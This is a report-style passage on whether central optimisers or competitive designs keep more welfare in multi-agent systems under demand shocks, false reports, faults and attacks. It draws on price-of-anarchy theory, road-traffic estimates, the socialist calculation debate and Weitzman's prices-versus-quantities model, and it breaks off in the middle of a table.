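# Central coordination versus competition in multi-agent systems: robustness and the failure modes of central optimisers

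## What is being compared, and what robustness means

A multi-agent system is a set of decision-makers (people, firms or computer programs) whose choices affect one another, usually because they draw on the same resources. There are two broad ways to run one. A central optimiser is a single decision-maker, human or machine, that chooses actions or allocations for many agents to maximise one stated objective. In a competitive design, each agent chooses for itself and pursues its own payoff. Much of the research on the two compares them when everything works, but the comparison may come out differently when agents err, lie, break down or come under attack.

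*Collaborative vehicle routing* (Gansterer and Hartl, 2017), a survey of research on carriers that share work, covers both central and decentralised planning. Under central planning, every firm discloses its orders, costs and vehicle capacities to one authority, such as an online platform, which assigns the orders and plans all the routes to maximise total profit. An early study of separate companies collecting goods from one distribution centre reported a gain of up to 30% from joint planning, and most later work reports 20 to 30%. These studies compare joint planning with firms that route their own trucks and exchange nothing, so the figures do not measure its advantage over competitive bidding. Most of the studies also assume that nothing unexpected happens.

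Firms that will not disclose their internal information can trade orders instead. In the auction that Gansterer and Hartl describe, each firm puts orders it would rather not carry into a common pool. An auctioneer groups them into bundles, because a distant delivery may attract a bidder only if it is combined with others nearby. The firms bid on the bundles, the auctioneer computes which bids to accept, and the firms divide the profit. A firm can try to exploit the auction by offloading its unprofitable orders and picking up attractive ones in return.

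### Who decides, whose interests count, who holds the information

The phrase "central versus competitive" runs these three matters together, and they can vary separately.

Moyaux (2022), in *Organisations (de-)centralised to a greater or lesser degree for allocating cities*, varied the decision-maker and the agents' aims independently. His simulated salesmen start from one depot and divide a set of cities among themselves. They are either selfish, each minimising his own route, or benevolent, each minimising the total. With nine benevolent salesmen, 55 locations and half an hour of computing time, a central authority found the shortest total route. The median was about 25% longer under an auction and about 35% longer under swaps between pairs of salesmen. A mixed arrangement, in which the authority grouped the cities into clusters and each salesman planned his own route, was about 45% longer.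 With selfish salesmen, the mixed arrangement beat both the auction and the pairwise swaps.

The benevolent salesmen who swap in pairs are a distributed team with one shared goal and no central coordinator. A result about such a team is not a result about competition, although researchers call both "decentralised".

Central computation can also serve only a few of the people it affects. RealPage sells software that recommends daily rents to landlords across the United States. The Department of Justice sued, and its antitrust chief said that the company "was replacing competition with coordination" (The MortgagePoint, *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm*, 2025). Landlords were free to ignore the recommendations, and RealPage maintains that its use of data lowered rents and vacancies. The company settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved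 the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). A separate $359.9 million settlement between renters and 41 landlords won final approval that October. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* notes that the landlords deny wrongdoing, that the court has not ruled on the allegations, and that claims against RealPage continue. If the renters are right, one program coordinated rents on behalf of landlords and did not account for tenants' losses.

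*Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes where information resides from where computation happens. Information about a population's wants is almost always dispersed, but the computation may be central, dispersed or something in between. In a sealed-bid auction, only the bidders know what the item is worth to them, and a central auctioneer applies a fixed rule to their bids. Freight platforms that run auctions likewise collect information from carriers before allocating loads and setting payments (*Posted Price versus Hybrid Mechanisms in Freight Transportation Marketplaces*, 2021). In the planning debate, the economists Oskar Lange and Friedrich Hayek disagreed about whether a centre can ever gather enough information. Armies and bureaucracies fall between central and dispersed computation, with reports passing up through layers of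 command and orders passing down.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Whose interests count | Who holds the information at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scheduler for the depot | The scheduler | All member firms, through total profit | The firms, which disclose it |
| Auction of delivery orders | Firms choose offers and bids; the auctioneer computes the result | Each firm pursues its own | The firms, which reveal part of it in bids |
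| Benevolent salesmen swapping cities | Pairs of salesmen | The whole team | Each salesman |
| Rent-pricing program, as the renters allege | The program recommends, landlords set the rent | The landlords | Landlords, who pool it in the program |

### Terms

An agent is anything that observes its situation, chooses and acts. Many recent experiments use agents built on large language models. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, define such an agent as a language model plus surrounding software that runs a loop of planning a step, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. They add that an organisation that governs every agent can change any of them unilaterally, but that misaligned incentives cause new failures when several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment. A thousand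 agents with one owner may therefore have less conflict of interest than two agents with different owners.

A stakeholder is anyone whose welfare the system's decisions affect, whether or not the objective includes them. At the depot, the stakeholders are the firms, their drivers, their customers and the people who live on the access road. A welfare function combines the payoffs of all counted stakeholders into one number to be maximised. In *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023), central planning maximises "social welfare", defined as the sum of the companies' profits, which excludes drivers and residents. A sum also doesn't reflect how profits are distributed. Profits of 90 and 10 have the same sum as profits of 50 and 50, but a rule that takes the lowest payoff, W = min(π₁, π₂), gives 10 for the first pair and 50 for the second.

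An externality is an effect of one agent's choice on others that the agent does not take into account, such as the delay that an extra truck at the gate causes for every truck behind it. A central scheduler can remove this externality because its objective includes the delayed firms. Reducing noise on the access road does not improve that objective unless it also includes the residents.

A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose every firm loads at eight because customers want morning deliveries. A firm that moved to ten on its own would lose customers, so nobody moves and everybody queues, even if an agreed rota would suit them all better. Competition can also come close to the best outcome. In the simulated transport economy of *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*,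 carriers and shippers bidding in separate auctions came within 10% of the best cargo movements after 36 bidding cycles and within 1% after 72. That result depended on carriers charging the cost of one extra unit, and on convexity, a condition that rules out economies of scale. The price of anarchy measures how far short competition can fall, as the ratio of total cost in the worst equilibrium to the lowest total cost achievable.

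A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into allocations and payments. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* lists four properties designers want from one: efficiency, individual rationality (nobody loses by taking part), incentive compatibility (telling the truth is each participant's best choice), and budget balance (the payments need no outside subsidy).

### Robust against what

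From here on, robustness means how much welfare a system keeps under a specified disturbance, as distinct from its welfare when all goes well. *Structural robustness and vulnerability of networks* (Schwarze, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a definition by the engineers David Alderson and John Doyle, in which a system is robust to the extent that a chosen property of it, as represented in a model, changes little under a chosen range of disturbances. Researchers must specify the system, the property, the disturbances and how they measure the change before they can say how robust the system is. Studies that specify these differently can seem to contradict each other. For example, one group found that denser food webs withstand species loss better, while another found the opposite for networks of species that help one another.

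Five disturbances cover most of the evidence on central and competitive systems:

- a demand shock, as when orders double before a holiday or the time for planning shrinks
- a false report, as when a firm overstates its costs to the scheduler
- a faulty agent, which may be a truck, a bidder's software or the scheduler itself
- a wrong objective, as when the scheduler minimises distance although customers care about punctuality
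- an attack, meaning deliberate damage by an insider or an outsider

An arrangement can pass one of these tests and fail another. Moyaux's central authority beat every alternative when it had more than about 28 seconds to plan for 121 cities, but with less than about seven seconds it did worse than leaving each city with its initial salesman.

The usual argument about a faulty scheduler favours distribution. According to *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026), a central controller can be a single point of failure, whereas traffic signals that rely on local observations can keep working when one intersection drops out. An agent that stays connected but misbehaves is a harder case for distribution. In *DecArena* (2026), a test of language-model agents that pass requests around a network, adversarial agents forwarded each request to the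 least promising neighbour. Efficiency fell from 71.5 to 33.8, and the damage depended on where the adversaries were in the network. Conflicting routing advice also hurt performance substantially, even though every link worked and the resources were still reachable. These agents were collaborating, so the experiment bears on distribution but did not test competition.

Auctions also have weak points. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes a comparison of six auction algorithms in which the best performer depended on how reliably bidders and auctioneer could communicate. Even when messages arrive, differences in bidders' wealth can distort the result. *Congestion-Based Slot Pricing in a Railway Auction Game* (2026) notes the concern that dominant train operators could use their financial strength to win track slots and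 move towards monopoly. Auctioning loading slots at a depot would carry the same risk.

### Measuring it

Suppose system X yields welfare of 100 in normal conditions and 40 under a certain fault, while system Y yields 80 and 70. A third system, Z, yields 30 whatever happens.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal welfare | 100 | 80 | 30 |
| Welfare under the fault (worst case) | 40 | 70 | 30 |
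| Loss | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Share retained | 40% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Largest shortfall from the best of the three | 30 | 20 | 70 |

X performs better in normal conditions, but Y loses less under the fault, retains a larger share of its normal welfare and has the better worst case. The choice also depends on how often the fault occurs. If its probability is p, average welfare is 100 − 60p for X and 80 − 10p for Y, so X has the higher average when p is below 0.4. Someone who cannot estimate p, or cannot survive welfare falling to 40, has reason to prefer Y anyway.

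Z shows how ratios can mislead. It keeps all of its performance during the fault but is still the worst system in the table, even then. *Beyond Robustness* (2021) gives the loss of performance during a disruption as the classical measure, and *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (2021) uses the fraction of original performance that a group keeps, regardless of its nominal level. Z would score perfectly on both. *Resiliency and Robustness of Complex, Multi-Genre Networks* (2016) avoids this problem by comparing two systems with equal normal performance under the same unexpected impact. Real alternatives rarely start out equal, so it is safer to report both the normal and the disturbed levels.

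Economists who design auctions use a different benchmark. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares a mechanism with the best one for the same environment, not with its own performance under normal conditions, and shows that the choice of criterion changes the design. For example, a seller faces one buyer whose value for an item lies between 1 and 100. To maximise the lowest possible revenue, the seller should charge 1, which guarantees a sale but can forgo 99. To minimise the largest possible regret (the gap between the best possible revenue and the actual revenue), the seller should draw a random price that is never below about 37. Regret then never exceeds 37, but a buyer with a low value buys nothing. To guarantee the largest fraction of the best possible revenue, the seller should draw a random price from the whole range, which secures about 18% whatever the buyer's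 value.

Recovery is distinct from robustness, and many authors reserve the word "resilience" for it. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes systems that recover well from a bad starting state but fail under persistent noise, and others that do the reverse.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. Hartline reviews a proof about a buyer and a seller, one of whom is chosen by coin toss to name a take-it-or-leave-it price. In every equilibrium of the kind the proof considers, the pair secure at least half the gains that any mechanism facing the same incentives could deliver. The proof does not cover a buyer whose software has crashed. Simulation lets a researcher change the arrangement and hold the rest fixed, but its results can depend on what the model omits.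 Moyaux counted the solver's computing time but not the time messages take to travel, which favours arrangements that need many rounds of messages. Experiments such as *DecArena* subject working agents to a disturbance the researcher chooses and can establish cause, for those agents and those tasks. Field comparisons involve real stakes and stakeholders, but places that adopt central allocation usually differ in other ways from places that do not. They still matter because, as Schwarze and colleagues warn, the robustness of many real systems is very different from that of well-studied models. A case record can show that a failure happened and how, but not how often such failures happen, and a settlement like RealPage's leaves even the facts in dispute. Scenario arguments can show what would follow from certain premises about systems that nobody has built yet, but a reader who doubts a premise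 has no data to check it against.

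## How much welfare self-interested competition loses in theory

The most exact results on how much welfare competition loses come from models of road traffic. Each driver picks a route, each extra car slows the road it is on, and welfare falls as drivers' total travel time rises. The central optimiser picks everyone's route. In the basic models nothing breaks down and nobody lies, so the results measure the loss from self-interest alone.

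### Pigou's two roads

*The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) traces the standard example to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 imagined two roads between the same two places. Suppose 1,000 drivers make the trip. The wide road always takes 1 minute. The narrow road takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it, so it takes a full minute only when everyone is on it.

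Drivers who care only about their own time take the narrow road because it is never slower. With all 1,000 drivers on it, each trip takes 1 minute, for a total of 1,000 driver-minutes. A central optimiser would send 500 drivers down each road. Trips would then take 1 minute on the wide road and half a minute on the narrow one, for a total of 750 driver-minutes. The price of anarchy is 1,000/750, or 4/3.

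The difference comes from an externality. When x drivers are on the narrow road, one more driver spends about x/1000 minutes there and also adds 1/1000 of a minute to each of the other x trips. The central optimiser includes both amounts of time, so it stops adding drivers when 2x/1000 reaches 1 minute, the travel time on the wide road, at x = 500. No trip takes longer under the central plan than under self-interest. But the plan is unstable, because any driver on the wide road could cut their trip to about half a minute by switching.

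### Braess's paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everyone down. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a version that is easy to scale to 1,000 drivers. Two routes connect the start to the destination. Each has a narrow stretch that takes x/1000 minutes, where x is the number of drivers on it, and a wide stretch that always takes 1 minute. One route starts with the narrow stretch and the other ends with it. The drivers split evenly and each trip takes 1.5 minutes, which is also the best possible result.

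Now the city opens a shortcut that connects the midpoints of the routes and takes no time to cross. Drivers can use it to take both narrow stretches and skip both wide ones. Since a narrow stretch is never slower than a wide one, everybody does this, and each trip takes 2 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because a wide stretch takes as long as a full narrow one. The total rises from 1,500 to 2,000 driver-minutes while the optimum stays at 1,500, so the ratio is again 4/3.

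A central optimiser can't lose from an extra road because it can leave the road empty, but self-interested drivers have no way to agree to do that.

### How large the loss can be

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any network where delays are linear, meaning that each road takes a fixed time plus an amount proportional to its traffic. This holds regardless of the network's size or the number of origins and destinations.

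The proof starts from the equilibrium and halves the traffic on every road. If a road with traffic x has delay ax + b, an extra driver adds 2ax + b to the total delay, and at half the traffic this equals the delay that each driver experiences at full traffic. The halved pattern therefore carries half the trips with the least total delay, which is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total. Each trip in the other half adds at least the equilibrium delay, so that half adds at least half of the equilibrium total. The optimum is therefore at least three quarters of the equilibrium total, which gives the ratio of 4/3.

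The loss is larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic. The table varies only the delay on the narrow road in Pigou's example. In every row, all 1,000 self-interested drivers take that road, and their travel time totals 1,000 driver-minutes.

| Minutes on the narrow road | Drivers the optimum puts there | Optimal total (driver-minutes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x/1000 | 500 | 750 | 1.33 |
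| (x/1000)² | 577 | 615 | 1.63 |
| (x/1000)³ | 630 | 528 | 1.90 |
| (x/1000)⁴ | 669 | 465 | 2.15 |
| (x/1000)¹⁰ | 787 | 285 | 3.51 |

With a tenth-power delay, the narrow road stays fast until it is nearly full, so moving 213 drivers off it saves each remaining driver almost the whole minute. As the power rises, the optimal total approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the exact ratio for quadratic delays as 3√3/(3√3 − 2). Roughgarden proved that two-node networks of parallel roads include the worst cases for almost any class of delays, so the worst ratio depends on how steep the delays are, not on how complicated the network is.

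Roughgarden and Tardos also found a bound that holds however steeply delays rise with traffic, provided they are continuous and never fall as traffic grows. Total travel time under self-interest is never more than the optimal total for twice as much traffic. In the tenth-power example, a central optimiser with 2,000 drivers would still send 787 down the narrow road and the other 1,213 down the wide one. Their total would be about 1,285 driver-minutes, compared with 1,000 driver-minutes for half as many self-interested drivers.

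That bound requires agents who each control a negligible share of the traffic or who can divide their traffic among several routes. It can fail when a few large agents must each send all their traffic along a single route. Roughgarden and Tardos built a network with two such agents in which the optimal total delay stays below 4, while the total delay at one equilibrium can be arbitrarily high. In a larger version, a central optimiser could route many times as much traffic with less total delay than at equilibrium. Both networks have links whose delays rise steeply near capacity, as they do in ordinary queues. An industry with a few big shippers may resemble these examples more than it resembles city commuting.

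### Smoothness, and agents that never reach equilibrium

All these bounds assume that agents reach an equilibrium. They may not, since some games have no equilibrium in which each player sticks to one choice, and in others finding one is computationally intractable. Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, showed that many bounds still hold when agents do not reach equilibrium. His results are for atomic games, in which each player is large enough to affect the others' costs.

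Let s be any outcome of the game and o the best one. Write Cᵢ(s) for player i's cost in s and C(s) for the sum over all players. Now suppose that player i alone switches to its part in o while everyone else keeps to s, and call its new cost Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ). A game is smooth, with parameters λ and μ, if the following inequality holds whatever outcomes s and o stand for:

Σ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s)

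The left side adds up what the players would pay if each made its switch alone. Small values of λ and μ mean that other players' current choices can do only limited harm to a player who switches. If μ is below 1, three steps lead to the bound:

1. By definition, C(s) = Σ Cᵢ(s).
2. If s is a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching alone, so Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for every player, and C(s) ≤ Σ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ).
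3. Smoothness then gives C(s) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s), and rearranging gives C(s)/C(o) ≤ λ/(1 − μ).

Suppose each shared resource has an affine cost, equal to a times its number of users plus b. If a resource has z users in s and y users in o, each of those y players would find at most z + 1 users there, including itself, if it alone switched from its choice in s to its choice in o. For all non-negative integers y and z, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z². The game is therefore smooth with λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

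A small example reaches that limit. Three trucks share six loading bays, and each bay takes as many minutes as it has trucks.

| | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | A1, B1 | A2, A3, B2 |
| Truck 2 | A2, B2 | A3, A1, B3 |
| Truck 3 | A3, B3 | A1, A2, B1 |

If all three trucks take the short option, each needs 2 minutes and the total is 6. If all three take the long option, every A bay has two trucks and every B bay has one, so each truck needs 5 minutes and the total is 15. Truck 1 gains nothing by switching back alone, because it would be the third truck at A1 and the second at B1, and would still need 5 minutes. The trucks can therefore be stuck with a total time 5/2 times the optimum.

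The proof uses equilibrium only in step 2, where it compares each player's cost with the cost of one alternative, its part in o. Suppose instead that the players meet repeatedly and adjust their choices. A player learns without regret if, in the long run, its average cost is no higher than that of the best single choice it could have stuck to throughout. Its part in o is one choice it could have stuck to, so if every player learns without regret, step 2 holds on average over time. Roughgarden shows that the average total cost is then at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum, plus an error that shrinks towards zero. Simple algorithms can learn without regret using only a player's own past choices and payoffs. The players need not know one another's aims, and their choices can keep cycling for ever.

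Smoothness therefore gives competition a robust guarantee, which doesn't weaken at all if agents fail to settle into equilibrium and weakens gradually if they also make mistakes. When each player's cost may be up to a fraction ε above that of its best alternative, the bound becomes (1 + ε)λ/(1 − μ(1 + ε)). With affine costs, errors of 10% raise it from 2.5 to about 2.9, and errors of 50% raise it to 5. A similar argument covers auctions that sell several items separately, each to its highest bidder at the second-highest bid. These auctions achieve at least half the best possible welfare if extra items are worth less to bidders who already have some and nobody bids more than the items are worth to them. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) extends such bounds to players who are unsure of one another's preferences, provided those preferences are statistically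 independent.

The guarantee is loose, since a ratio of 5/2 allows costs 150% above the optimum. Roughgarden and Tardos also assume that users are "selfish (but not malicious)", and the smoothness argument likewise needs every player to try to keep its own cost down. This excludes an attacker who accepts delays in order to delay others, and a bidding program that has crashed. Some games are not smooth at all. For example, when players build a network link by link, one player's change of strategy can disconnect the network and make costs infinite.

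### Estimates for real roads

According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the worst cases typically need delicately tuned traffic and delays. Estimated losses on actual road networks are mostly well below those worst cases.

*The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn, Jeong and Gastner, 2007) models the main roads of Boston, London and New York. The Boston network had 88 intersections and 246 one-way links, with delays that rose with the tenth power of traffic. For trips from Harvard Square to Boston Common, the ratio between the equilibrium and the optimum peaked at about 1.30, with 10,000 vehicles an hour. The highest ratio was 1.24 for a trip across London and 1.28 for one across New York. The worst possible ratio for tenth-power delays is 3.51 (see the table above). The city ratios are calculations for one origin and one destination at a time, not observations of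 drivers.

Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in a paper also called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to infer where drivers were going and how they responded to delays. Their estimates of the price of anarchy averaged about 1.5.

In *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017) tracked individual students in Singapore with sensors that recorded their locations every 13 seconds. After cleaning the data, they had 32,588 morning trips by 15,875 students. They divided the recorded travel times by the times Google's route planner gave for the same journeys, and got 1.11 with its heavy-traffic times and 1.22 with its light-traffic times. They presented these ratios as lower and upper bounds on the price of anarchy.

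But the fastest route for one traveller is not a coordinated plan for everyone. A revised version, *Routing Games in the Wild* (2017), explains that estimating the true optimum would require the demand for every journey and the delay function of every road. It instead compares recorded travel times with times on nearly empty roads. Coordination could not make trips faster than they would be on empty roads, so the resulting ratio of 1.34 is an upper limit on the price of anarchy. The limit was 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to driving, where route choice matters most, and the car figure is consistent with either a large or a small loss.

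The students had not quite reached an equilibrium either. Among neighbours who went to the same school at about the same time by the same kind of transport, students other than the fastest took a median of 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest. Singapore's traffic was also partly under central control. Monnot and colleagues mention that car owners must buy a licence that often costs more than the car, so the government was already limiting how many people drove.

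The ratio doesn't measure how congested a network is. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes the pattern that Youn and her colleagues found in all three cities, where the ratio is 1 in light traffic, fluctuates in between and returns to 1 in heavy traffic. (It doesn't return to 1 on every network; *When is selfish routing bad?* has a counterexample with parallel roads.) If 100,000 drivers used Pigou's two roads, they would spend a total of 100,000 minutes travelling if each chose selfishly, compared with 99,750 at the optimum. Monnot and colleagues point out that a city in complete gridlock can therefore have a ratio close to 1.

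### The centre in the comparison

The optimum in all these ratios assumes a centre that knows every trip and every delay, that everyone obeys, and that never fails. Real centres do not have this knowledge. The price of anarchy is therefore an upper limit on what a real centre could save, and a faulty centre can produce a worse outcome than having no centre at all.

Suppose a crash makes Pigou's narrow road five times slower, so that it takes 5x/1000 minutes. A centre that hasn't detected the crash keeps sending 500 drivers down it, where each takes 2.5 minutes, and the total for both roads is 1,750 driver-minutes. Self-interested drivers who can see the queue would leave the narrow road until only 200 remained. Both roads would then take 1 minute, for a total of 1,000, close to the new optimum of 950. Compared with competition, the centre saved 250 driver-minutes before the crash but now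 adds 750. Competition's advantage would be smaller if drivers also learned of the crash late.

The theorems also assume a fixed game, in which the number of trips is given and nobody builds a road, goes out of business or joins with a rival. Runs and collusion among AI agents both fall outside these assumptions. A market might do better than the theorems indicate if competition leads someone to open a faster route, or do worse if the largest firms combine.

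### Tolls and partial control

A centre can recover much of the loss without choosing anyone's route, by charging each driver for the delay they cause others. On Pigou's narrow road, that charge is worth x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. With 500 drivers on the road, each spends half a minute travelling and pays a toll worth another half minute, so the two roads are equally attractive and nobody wants to switch. Roughgarden and Tardos restate an older general result that such charges make the equilibrium match the optimum, under mild conditions on the delays.

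Whether the drivers gain depends on where the toll money goes. The 500 drivers on the narrow road pay tolls worth 250 driver-minutes, which equals the time saved. If the authority keeps the money, each driver's travel time and toll together are worth 1 minute, the same as before the toll. Youn and colleagues make the same objection for the delay functions that civil engineers use. A toll at the wrong level may also do harm. In a simulation of Zurich with 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) found that inefficiency tended to rise as the toll per kilometre increased, and fell only at higher tolls.

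Closing roads is another option. Youn and colleagues found six links in Boston, seven in London and twelve in New York whose closure would shorten trips on the route they chose in each city. Different starting points and destinations could change the list, and finding the best set of closures is computationally hard in general.

A centre can also direct only some of the traffic. If it sends 250 of Pigou's 1,000 drivers down the wide road, the other 750 take the narrow road in 45 seconds each. Total travel time is then 812.5 driver-minutes, so controlling a quarter of the drivers recovers three quarters of the loss. Roughgarden proved, but only for networks of parallel roads, that controlling a constant fraction of the traffic keeps total travel time within a constant factor of the optimum, even when delays rise very steeply with traffic.

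Even this much control needs drivers who accept a slower route. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, studied what a navigation app could achieve if drivers tolerated small detours. They put ten copies of Pigou's network in a row and had each driver take the wide road in one of them. Every route was then about 1% slower than the fastest, yet every trip took 9% less time than under self-interest. They chose this network to make the gain large, and on a single copy the gain is only about as large as the detour. With linear delays, drivers who accept routes 1% slower than the fastest can also raise total travel time to roughly 10% above the ordinary equilibrium.

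## What a central optimiser needs to know

Reaching the optimum in the routing models requires a centre that knows every trip and every delay. Economists began debating in 1920 whether a centre could know that much about a whole economy, and they have reopened this "socialist calculation debate" because of AI.

### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not allocate resources sensibly. If the state owns every mine, machine and factory, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices and planners cannot tell which way of making something is cheapest.

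Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied that planners could find prices by trial and error. The Mises Institute's *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* outlines his scheme from the opposing side. Consumer goods trade freely, state enterprises plan production as private owners would, and a central planning board sets prices for the enterprises. Suppose the board sets tin at 10 a tonne, and factories order 120 tonnes while the mines offer 100. The board raises the price. If tin piles up instead, the board lowers it. The board keeps adjusting the price until orders match output.

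Lange's board needs to know only the gap between orders and output for each good, not how a factory works. Managers still choose what to produce and how, so the board is a less controlling central optimiser than a scheduler that assigns every route.

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that separate people hold the information about resources and wants in scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces. If one mind had all of it, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling the half-empty holds of tramp steamers. A central board works from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter most to the decision.

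Hayek thought central planning was difficult because conditions change. If nothing unexpected ever happened, a board could draw up one plan and keep to it. In practice, suppliers fail every day and others step in. In his best-known example, a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, users economise, and producers of substitutes respond, although hardly any of them know which event occurred. In this report's terms, this is a claim about robustness to a supply or demand shock. Hayek did not claim that the adjustment is perfect, and he thought the price system worked less well as prices became more rigid.

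Lange later suggested that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than half a second, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. Hayek's objection was about the numbers that go into the equations, which a faster computer does not supply.

### Dispersed, tacit and undiscovered knowledge

Hayek's argument contains three claims, and an answer to one can leave the others standing.

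- **The data are dispersed.** Each person holds a small part of what a planner needs. In principle, they could all report it.
- **Some of the data are tacit.** People know things that they cannot put into words. Hayek did not use the word "tacit" in 1945, but in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), he described skills that their owners could not recite in detail or report to a government agency.
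- **Some of the data come to light only through competition.** In the same lecture, Hayek described competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, including which things are worth producing at all.

The Cosmos Institute illustrates discovery with the Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched one in 1979 against the company's objections. Consumers could not have told a planner that they wanted one, because the product itself partly created that preference. The example also shows that discovery can happen inside a large company if someone there is free to take the risk.

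Lange's scheme handles dispersed data fairly well, since managers keep their own information and the board watches for shortages and surpluses. Managers can also use skills they could not explain to the board. The scheme handles discovery less well, because the board can adjust only the prices of goods on its list, and a manager who must follow rules has little reason to risk making something nobody has asked for.

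Discovery is also the hardest of the three claims to test. Hayek conceded that if nobody knows in advance which facts competition should find, nobody can measure how well it finds them. Researchers can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that do not, and he asserted, without giving evidence, that the competitive ones have historically done better. He also thought it unfair to judge a market against an ideal that no known procedure can reach, and the price of anarchy is a comparison of that kind.

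### How much agents must communicate

Mathematical economists studied the claim about dispersed data by asking how many numbers agents must exchange to establish that an allocation is efficient. Leonid Hurwicz set up the problem. He and others, notably Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces* (1974), showed that in well-behaved economies no procedure needs fewer numbers than a competitive market.

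With N agents and L goods, the market needs N(L − 1) numbers for the relative prices and everybody's trades. For 1,000 agents and 100 goods, that is 99,000. A planner who leaves people's preferences private and always reaches an efficient allocation needs at least as many. "Well-behaved" excludes externalities and economies of scale, and a technical condition stops agents from packing several numbers into one. The theorem covers only the information agents need to confirm that an allocation is efficient, and they may need much more to find one.

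In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman argued that a centre needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity. One price can serve many producers, whereas each needs a separate order, but he called this "a pretty thin reed" on which to rest the case for prices. He pointed out that companies almost never run their divisions through internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale and given up. His objection applies to prices that a centre sets, as Lange's board would, but not to market prices, because in a market nobody has to know the right price beforehand.

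Markets no longer save on communication when the value of one item depends on which others come with it, as with the bundles of delivery orders that carriers bid for. Noam Nisan and Ilya Segal (2006) studied how to divide indivisible items between two bidders in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*. They found that, in the worst case, a procedure that always finds the best division must reveal a price for every bundle. Ten items form 1,023 bundles, and 30 form more than a billion.

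To see why, suppose that a bundle with fewer than half the items is worth 0 to a bidder and a bundle with more than half is worth 1. A bundle with exactly half the items may be worth either, and its value can't be inferred from the values of other bundles of that size. With 30 items there are 155,117,520 such bundles, and Nisan and Segal proved that the bidders must exchange at least that many bits. The number of messages they need grows exponentially with the number of items even if they only want to guarantee a larger share of the possible gains than auctioning everything as one lot would.

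This limit applies to both auctions and planners, even if everybody reports honestly. A more powerful central computer does not remove it, because the limit comes from how much the bidders must communicate. In practice, auctions and planners must either accept less than the optimum or rely on bidders' values following simpler patterns than in the worst case.

### Setting a price or giving an order

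A centre that lacks information can still choose how much of a decision to leave to others. Weitzman compared ordering a fixed quantity of one product with announcing a price and letting a profit-seeking producer choose the quantity. In his model, welfare is the benefit of the output minus its cost, and the disturbance is a change in costs that only the producer sees.

Let x be the amount by which output differs from the quantity the centre would order. Near that quantity, the changes in benefit and cost are approximately:

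benefit: B′x + ½B″x²

cost: (C′ + a)x + ½C″x²

B′ and C′ are the benefit and expected cost of one more unit, and they are equal at the planned quantity. B″ is negative because each extra unit brings less benefit than the last, and C″ is positive because each costs more. The cost shock, a, averages zero and has variance σ². The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Under an order, output stays at the planned quantity, so x = 0.
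2. Under a price, the best the centre can do is to announce C′. The producer expands until one more unit costs as much as it earns, so C′ + a + C″x = C′, and x = −a/C″.
3. Putting this x into benefit minus cost cancels B′ and C′, and leaves a²B″/(2C″²) + a²/(2C″).
4. On average a² equals σ², which gives Weitzman's formula:

advantage of prices = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Prices do better when the cost of an extra unit changes faster with output than its benefit does, and orders do better when the benefit changes faster. Suppose the shock is +3 or −3 with equal probability, so its variance is 9. The table shows output after a shock of +3, which raises the cost of production.

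| | Cost changes faster (B″ = −1, C″ = 3) | Benefit changes faster (B″ = −3, C″ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
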